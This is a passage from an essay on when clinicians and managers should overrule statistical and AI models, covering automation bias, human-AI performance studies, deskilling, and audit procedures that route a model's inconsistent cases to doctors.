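Laboratory participants have little experience with the tasks and only the information the researchers give them. Managers and social workers know more, so their overrides might be better.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, which matters because many people leave these jobs within months.

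The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one while a yellow or green one was available. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. If those managers had made exceptions because they noticed something that the test missed, their workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers.

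The exceptions may not have been what led to shorter stays, because managers might have made more of them in places where it is hard to keep staff and workers would have left early anyway. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at green applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired later. These workers tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the manager had hired ahead of them. This comparison is more convincing because both workers came from the same pool of applicants. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the output data they had.

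Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation, aided by a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the model's inputs and display scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

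The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They hadn't been told about the fault, but they could talk to the caller and look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how long workers stayed, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether hotline staff resisted faulty scores. The hotline study didn't measure whether children were safer as a result, and it doesn't show that staff could improve on the scores when the system was working properly. Still, the contrast fits Meehl's argument, because the hotline workers had facts that the faulty calculation had got wrong, while the managers probably relied mostly on impressions from interviews.

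An employer could use this difference to decide which overrides to allow. For example, a hospital could require nurses to name a specific fact that was missing or wrong in the model's input before they overrule it. An unrecorded overdose would qualify, but a nurse's experience with similar cases would not. This rule would block some good hunches, but the hiring study suggests that it would block more bad ones. Nurses could still overrule the model when a software fault gives it another patient's blood results, which is when hospitals most need overrides.

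### Whether doctors should supervise a better model

The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

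When people alone were better than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. We would expect this from the override condition, because people who are better than an AI at a task are probably also better at telling when to ignore it, while people who are worse often overrule it when it is right.

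The meta-analysis also found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it. So a hospital that lets doctors overrule a model may still get better decisions than it did without the model, but worse ones than the model would have made alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. They don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by letting doctors overrule a model they had worked with for years.

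*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) became the standard medical example. In late 2023 the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave it a single score covering all of these parts.

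The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. In the formal comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Many of the physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, so the trial can't show that they made those answers worse. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had an ordinary chat account and could ask whatever they liked. More than half of them used such chatbots less than once a month. The scoring also gave credit for listing relevant findings, which a language model can do at length, and GPT-4's result rests on three attempts at six cases. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and doctors' experience with them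 have changed so much.

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla made a much stronger claim in the medical journal *JAMA*. "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" argues that AI now equals or beats doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests and treatments, and managing chronic disease, and that it will be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. As AI improves, they write, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care", according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

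Two of the four, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, would benefit commercially if hospitals agreed. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

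The argument has two steps, and the evidence is stronger for the first, that AI beats doctors working alone. Emanuel and his co-authors cite results such as OpenAI's o3 putting the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of them. Another study found that patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients under ordinary care. That trial is unusual because it involved real patients, but adjusting one drug is a narrow task.

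The second step is the claim that AI alone also beats doctors who supervise it. For this the authors rely on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, Goh and colleagues' trial, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics treats the review as reaching a similar conclusion, but quotes it as finding only that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. If the two did about equally well, supervision neither improved accuracy nor worsened care.

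Emanuel also made a more general argument to Southwick, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. If a model made one error in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, doctors who overruled it on more than two in 1,000 would certainly make the decisions less accurate. But nobody has shown that a model is right 99.9% of the time on the decisions hospitals have to make. With an error rate of 8%, careful doctors would have many more errors to correct.

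The authors' main analogy is chess, where by 2017 computers had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program sees the whole position, whereas a doctor sometimes knows a decisive fact that isn't available to the AI. How often this happens is one of the two sides' main disagreements. As epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes, the authors make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

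They also expect doctors to become worse supervisors. Medical Economics reports that they cite algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the topic have found, and "deskilling", the loss of skills that people no longer practise. For example, endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies showed signs of deskilling. If they are right about deskilling, overrides that help this year could do harm in five years, even with the same model and the same doctors.

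### The replies

The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. His question is about what patients want. They might not be safer with a doctor in charge, and their preferences might change if they learned that they weren't.

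Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Wired*, says he criticised the *JAMA* paper for relying partly on simulations and citing some studies that contradict it. His example appears to be the Oxford study, in which people did no better with a chatbot than with their usual methods at home.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler dismiss the Oxford study in a reply published by Wachter (2026) in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, pointing out that the participants were only playing patients. Someone who had read that a character had the worst headache of his life might type "bad headache", but a person who really had that headache would not. This is a fair criticism of the study's estimate of how much information patients leave out, but it doesn't explain why two participants who sent very similar messages about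 a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice.

They offer better evidence from a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned the patient by chat and produced recommendations, which the physician could see before deciding what to do. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as better in about 21% of visits and the physician's as better in about 11%, with no difference in the rest. So when one was better, it was the AI's about two-thirds of the time. If the physicians had considered and rejected the AI's advice in those visits, their overrides would have done more harm than good.

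But nobody knows how many of the physicians looked at the AI's recommendations. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, the company behind the system, paid for the study. The study addresses the question more directly than simulated cases do, but it can't settle whether supervision worsens care. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning patients to the same model with or without a doctor who could overrule it, and then measuring their health.

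Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is also mainly concerned with health outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he argues that decades of work on the quality of care have shown that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which an AI tool improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but had no detectable effect on treatment failure.

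Ranji is right that hospitals need such evidence before replacing doctors. But the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so it doesn't show how the tool would have performed alone. His argument weakens the case for using AI alone, but it doesn't support letting doctors overrule the AI, because nobody has shown that overrides make patients healthier either.

Other doctors defend supervision because they think a person must answer for the result. The AMA framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that physicians remain responsible for weighing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a stronger view from Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked with Goh on the GPT-4 trial. They think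 doctors must stay accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes.

Part of this argument is that people may know something the model doesn't. A patient may accept a worse chance of survival to avoid a treatment that would make her miss her daughter's wedding, and if nobody has told the model, its recommendation is wrong for her. Like Meehl's broken leg, this is a good reason to override the model. The rest of the argument doesn't require a doctor to have the last word on every case. Hospitals already answer for the results of laboratory machines, even though doctors don't change the readings to fit their own impressions. A hospital could answer for a model's decisions in the same way, by testing the model, deciding where to use it and compensating the patients it harms.

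## Why reviewers miss the model's errors

Staff who are free to overrule a model may still accept its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. They can make an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when a nurse sends a man home because the model rated him low-risk, although the blood pressure on her screen is dangerously low. Missing a problem because the model didn't flag it is an error of omission.

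In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in a flight simulator. Half flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it missed events when it gave no prompt, and followed its advice even when the instruments contradicted it. The students without it did better.

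*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. The complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they do in most hospitals.

Omission errors also occur in medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In that research, wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without the software. Alberdi and colleagues warn against blaming such errors on "over-reliance", because the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes.

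### Why a better model is harder to check

Suppose a doctor spends two minutes checking each of a model's decisions and catches every error. If the model is wrong 8% of the time, she finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking. If it is wrong 0.8% of the time, she finds one about every four hours, and her attention will very likely wander.

She also has better reason to defer to a more accurate model. In the earlier example, a doctor with 80% accuracy was wrong in 74% of her disagreements with a model that had 92% accuracy. If the model had 99% accuracy, she would be wrong in 96% of them. Always deferring to the better model would be sensible, but she would then accept all of its errors.

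This is no reason to choose a worse model. If doctors catch half the errors of a model that is wrong 8% of the time, 4% of its decisions are still wrong. A model that is wrong 1% of the time does better even if they catch nothing. But the hospital shouldn't assume that review will make the better model much safer.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known medical experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group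 rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how often this would happen in a clinic, since the AI was simulated and no hospital would knowingly use one that was wrong 30% of the time. The effect may also have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

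*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, while the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

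The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the ordinary advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. If the whole 14-point loss came from the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but the physicians who took it still did worse with the flawed advice.

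Planted errors may be more or less convincing than a model's own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used errors a GPT-4o system made by itself. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The system produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them only in consultations chosen at random. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't.

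The difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% is more interesting, because those doctors agreed with a wrong answer they had never seen. Hard cases mislead both people and models, so some apparent deference is a shared mistake that even a reviewer with no automation bias would miss. Overall, the system raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

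Experiments disagree on whether doctors follow bad advice from an AI. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians on skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The physicians' accuracy held steady. But *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations based on the images gave no significant protection.

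Urging staff to be more suspicious of the model could lead to more errors. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. Suppose nurses did the same with a model that makes yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 patients and is wrong about 80. They would correct 40 errors and miss the other 40, but they would also introduce about 153 new errors by rejecting correct decisions.

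There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found them nearly indistinguishable. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

### Contradictions that no reviewer sees

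In ordinary use, a model's incoherence can't put reviewers on their guard, because they see each case once, in one wording, with one answer. A doctor who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet once about the anaemic patient in Landon and colleagues' paper would have seen a single recommendation, with no sign that the model was almost as likely to recommend the opposite.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six cases each and a GPT-4 system to discuss them with. The researchers happened to notice that the system could suggest different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case. They could compare all the transcripts, whereas each physician had only her own.

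Doctors don't discover the problem through experience on the ward either. If the model gives different advice about two similar patients, a doctor can usually find some difference between them that seems to justify it. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because it can produce a plausible explanation for either answer. The contradictions therefore don't cause algorithm aversion, but doctors also don't notice the errors behind them.

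Sometimes two nurses enter the same patient, or a patient sends a second message because she didn't like the first reply. These repeats can reveal inconsistent decisions without a separate test, but only if someone compares the records.

### Whether to show the disagreement

Software could run the model twice on every case and alert the reviewer when the answers differ. If a model makes yes-or-no decisions with 95% accuracy and gives different answers on 4% of cases, the reviewer would get 40 alerts per 1,000 patients. In about 20 of those cases, the answer the reviewer would otherwise have seen is wrong, so about half the alerts would catch an error, a rate few hospital alarms match.

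People soon ignore alerts that have a poor record. A 2006 research review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Something similar can happen with language models. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in 16 Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians ignored many useful recommendations. In a parallel study, they said they had lost confidence in the tool when its responses were off target.

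Doctors could also quickly learn to ignore alerts about disagreement if the software runs the model too many times. With ten runs per case and an alert for any disagreement, even a model that gives its less common answer only 10% of the time would trigger an alert for about two in three patients. The number of runs and the amount of disagreement that triggers an alert need to be set in advance.

Even good alerts can cause omission errors. In the example with 40 alerts per 1,000 patients, the model makes 50 errors, and only 20 of them trigger an alert. Suppose a doctor would have caught 20 of the 50 without alerts. With alerts she catches 16 of the 20 flagged errors, so she must also catch at least four of the other 30 to do as well as before. If she assumes the model is right whenever there is no alert, she misses all 30, and four more errors go uncaught than before, even though the hospital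 has paid for a second run.

The content of the alert may matter too, but few studies have directly tested the effect of showing reviewers a model's conflicting runs. Even the effect of different ways of explaining a diagnosis is unclear, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study. Seeing both answers might make a doctor think harder, or it might let her pick the one she already favoured. Hiding both answers and asking the doctor to decide the case herself might be safer.

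### Who should judge first

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's answer should be less swayed by it. Xu and colleagues found that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

Everett and colleagues directly compared physicians who saw the AI's analysis first with physicians who wrote down their own answers first, and found no clear difference. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 82%, up from 75% for the answers they wrote before seeing the AI's analysis. The estimated gap was 3 points in favour of seeing the AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point gap but could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

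These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues'. In Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI alone scored 87%, well above unaided physicians, and nobody had planted errors, so deferring to it usually helped. The order that gives the best average score may also leave reviewers worst at catching the model's mistakes. A hospital that wants doctors there to catch mistakes should care more about how well they do that than about the average score.

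The trial also showed that physicians' answers influenced the model, even though it was told to disregard them. Physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software can prevent this by running the model on the case before passing it anything the doctor wrote.

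Doctors who answer a question before seeing a model's answer can still change their minds for bad reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, saw a model's answers with citations, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when doctors had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in only 31 of 48 cases. They kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they didn't. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with good-looking citations may have been more plausible anyway. Still, adding sources to a model's output doesn't guarantee better review.

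Another approach is to hide the model's answer from anyone who is still deciding. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets and compared it with giving people the AI's advice. Separate judgment was better by about 4.5 points on average, although 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

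In these datasets, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice, so the gain came from using the AI more, not from catching more of its errors. When the AI was right, people who had disagreed with it adopted its advice in only 34% of cases, while tie-breakers sided with it in 71%. When it was wrong, advised people rejected its answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers did so only 47% of the time because people tended to find the same cases hard. Separate judgment therefore did about 12 points worse than advice in those cases.

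Whether the procedure would beat a strong model used alone depends on how much the model's and doctors' errors overlap. If the model is again 92% accurate, doctors are 80% accurate and all their errors are independent, then among 1,000 patients the model and the first doctor are both right in 736 cases, only the doctor in 64 and only the model in 184. A tie-breaker who is right 80% of the time would choose correctly in about 51 of the 64 cases and 147 of the 184, for a total accuracy of 93.4%. If tie-breakers do only as well as those in Berger and colleagues' data, they would choose correctly in about 30 and 131, and total accuracy would be 89.7%, which is lower than the model's own.

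Doctors may also do better if something makes them stop when they disagree with the model. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, then showed them GPT-5.2's answers. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the model gave the right final diagnosis in 71.7% of cases, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible for every decision made no difference (59.6%), and telling them that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers may have done harm (49.6%). The study needs repeating, because each group had only 24 physicians and the cases were adapted from a licensing exam. But reminders at points of disagreement would take little effort to add, and this evidence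 suggests that the common general statement that "the doctor remains responsible" does not help.

### Planted errors and time to review

Airports keep screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A hospital could similarly mix recommendations known to be wrong with the model's real ones, as long as the software reveals the planted ones before they affect a patient's care.

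Planting errors among the model's decisions would show how well review works. If doctors catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Planted errors would also make checking more rewarding, because reviewers would have more errors to find. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, adding four planted errors to every 100 decisions raises the share of wrong answers to nearly 5%. The planted errors should come from the model's own past mistakes, because reviewers would catch obvious blunders more easily than the model's real errors. The hospital also has to count how many right decisions the doctors overrule, since doctors could catch more planted errors just by rejecting more decisions.

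The hospital could test whether a doctor is checking the model's answers by showing her the same case twice, several weeks apart, once with each of the model's conflicting answers. If her decision changes whenever the model's does, she probably isn't checking.

Giving reviewers more time might not make them less likely to follow an AI's bad advice, though it might limit the damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, and 38 of those moves turned a right judgment into a wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often these errors happened, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

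What reviewers can do with their time probably matters more than how much of it they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. If a recommendation depends on one blood result, showing that result beside the recommendation may help the reviewer more than another minute with a page of fluent reasoning.

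### Losing the skill to review

To catch the model's errors, a reviewer has to be able to decide the case herself, and using a model every day may erode that ability. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* distinguishes this loss of skill, or deskilling, from "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire the skills, and "mis-skilling", in which they learn to make the model's mistakes.

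The study people usually cite on deskilling is Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after, a difference of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

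A fall that large in experienced doctors is worrying, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The study wasn't randomised, it had no comparison centres without AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts. If so, their performance might recover quickly without it.

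Even if the whole effect is real, colonoscopies done with the AI may still find more adenomas than doctors used to find alone. The loss of skill matters when the AI is switched off and when doctors are supposed to notice what it missed. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's misses should have them decide some cases without it and track how often they are right. Having them judge every case before seeing the AI's answer would give them more practice and wouldn't necessarily take much longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI gave its answer first.

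## Sending only the suspect cases to a person

A doctor who reviews every decision an accurate model makes spends most of her time on decisions that are already right. In a case-by-case audit, she decides only the cases that a test marks as suspect, such as those where the model contradicts itself. The audit reduces errors only if she does better than the model on those cases.

### The procedure

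Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide whether each of 1,000 patients needs to be seen the same day. For each patient, the software runs the model three times on the original description and three times on a reworded one, each time in a fresh session. Nobody has time to check every rewording, so simple changes, such as listing the same facts in a different order, are safer than having another language model paraphrase the description.

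Even recent models can give conflicting answers to the same request. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 judged five times in one day whether the tests of a glucose meter had included enough devices and measurements. It answered yes once and no once, citing a different study in the same document each time. The other three times, it answered that it couldn't determine this.

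The software then calculates the pairwise disagreement. Six answers make 15 pairs. If one answer differs from the other five, five pairs disagree (33%). If two differ from the other four, eight pairs disagree (53%), and an even split gives nine (60%). The hospital's threshold is 50%, so the software flags every case in which at least two answers differ from the rest. In all other cases, the most common answer becomes the decision.

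The choice of threshold largely determines how much work the doctors get. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers repeatedly asked four models how to treat 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, a repeat gave different advice from the first answer in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. If a hospital sent a doctor every case where the advice changed, it would send between one in eight and almost one in three after only one repeat, depending on the model.

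The flagged case goes to a doctor who hasn't seen the model's answers, since they could sway her. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that worked this way, called ScreenTrustCAD. Radiologists read the mammograms without knowing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent a mammogram to a panel discussion even if no radiologist had picked it out. Ideally the doctor also doesn't know which cases are suspect, so the hospital can mix some unflagged cases into her list. She decides each case as if there were no model, and on flagged cases her decision stands.

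Finally, the software records the six answers, the doctor's decision and, when it becomes known, the right decision. Finding that out can be the hardest part. In the German screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI alerted radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal. They could reject the alert, and nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to cancers that were missed. A triage service could check its decisions by phoning patients a week after sending them home.

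With enough of these records, the hospital can adjust the threshold. It may have to do so soon after starting, because a threshold that worked on old cases may not suit new ones. When researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 British screening sites, they had to reset the threshold because the data differed too much from the data in earlier tests, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

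### When review pays

In the earlier example of an error flag, the model is wrong about 80 of the 1,000 patients, and the flag marks 100 cases, including 40 of those errors. The model decides the other 900 cases alone and gets 40 wrong, so the total after review is 40 errors plus any the reviewer makes on the flagged cases.

| Who decides the 100 flagged cases | Right | Wrong | Total errors in 1,000 cases |
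|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| A doctor who is right on 70 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| A doctor who is right on 55 | 55 | 45 | 85 |
| A doctor who always agrees with the model | 60 | 40 | 80 |

If the model makes E errors, the flag marks n cases that include m of those errors, and the reviewer is wrong on a share h of the marked cases, then the total number of errors after review is E − m + hn. This is lower than E only if h is less than m/n, which is both the flag's precision and the model's error rate on the flagged cases. Here, the doctor has to be wrong on fewer than 40% of the flagged cases for review to reduce errors.

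This rule doesn't use the average accuracy of the model or the doctor. The model is right for 92% of all patients. A doctor who is right for only 80% of all patients, but 70% of the flagged ones, reduces the errors to 70. A doctor who is right for 90% of all patients, but 55% of the flagged ones, increases them to 85. So a hospital could be right to give the flagged cases to the doctor who is less accurate overall, and doctors may still be able to reduce the errors of a model that is more accurate on average than any of them.

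How accurate the doctor has to be depends on which cases are flagged. When a model gives opposite yes-or-no answers to two equivalent descriptions, a doctor only has to be right more than half the time to do better than picking an answer at random. If the flag also marks cases in which five out of six answers agree, the most common answer will usually be right more often than that, so the doctor has to be more accurate too. Disagreement also predicts error better in some models than in others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict how prone it was to mistakes about that concept.

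Lowering the threshold can make the audit worse while still leaving it better than no audit. Suppose the hospital starts flagging cases in which only one answer differs, which adds 100 cases, 12 of which the model gets wrong. The better of the two reviewers was right on 70 of the original 100 cases. The added cases are easier, and she is right on 80 of them, but her 20 errors replace the model's 12, so the total rises from 70 to 78. That is still below the 80 errors the hospital had without an audit, so if it made only that comparison, it would think the lower threshold was working. To choose a threshold, it should compare the doctor and the model on the added cases alone.

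The hospital should also consider how much harm each error does. Suppose 20 of the model's 40 errors on flagged cases send home a patient who needed to be seen, and the other 20 bring in a patient who didn't. The doctor who is right on only 55 cases makes 45 errors, but just five of them send home a patient who needed to be seen. If the hospital considers wrongly sending a patient home as bad as ten needless visits, the model's errors are equivalent to 220 needless visits and the doctor's to 90, so her review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

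### When people find the same cases hard

If the doctor with 80% accuracy did equally well on every kind of case, she would be right on 80 of the 100 flagged cases, and the total would fall to 60. But models tend to contradict themselves on unclear or borderline cases, and people may do badly on those too. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, when the AI's advice was wrong, tie-breakers who hadn't seen it still agreed with it about half the time.

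*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* provides some direct evidence of shared errors. Medical experts diagnosed 162 of 200 cases correctly, and the model got 14 of those wrong (9%). On the 38 cases the experts got wrong, the model made the same mistake on 10 (26%) and may have made different mistakes on some of the other 28. Its error rate was therefore at least three times as high on these 38 cases. The model seems to have had the experts' initial diagnoses to refer to, which may have exaggerated the overlap.

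As with overrides, the reviewer has a better chance if she can get information the model lacks, for example by phoning the patient. Specialists may also be better than the model at some kinds of case. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

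The hospital can find out in advance whether its doctors do better than the model on flagged cases by asking them to decide such cases from its records. It will need many of them. Suppose that on 100 flagged cases only the doctor is right on 25 and only the model is right on 15. The doctor leads by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. With 400 cases and the same proportions, it runs from about 4 to 16. If the software flags one case in ten, the hospital has to run the model on 4,000 old cases to get 400 flagged ones.

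### Deferring by confidence

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mostly by researchers at Google that applies the same rule to an AI's confidence score. An existing AI gives each mammogram or chest X-ray a score for how likely disease is. For every possible score, CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and clinicians were each right. If the clinicians did better at that score, it sends them the case, and otherwise the AI decides. The user can choose how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

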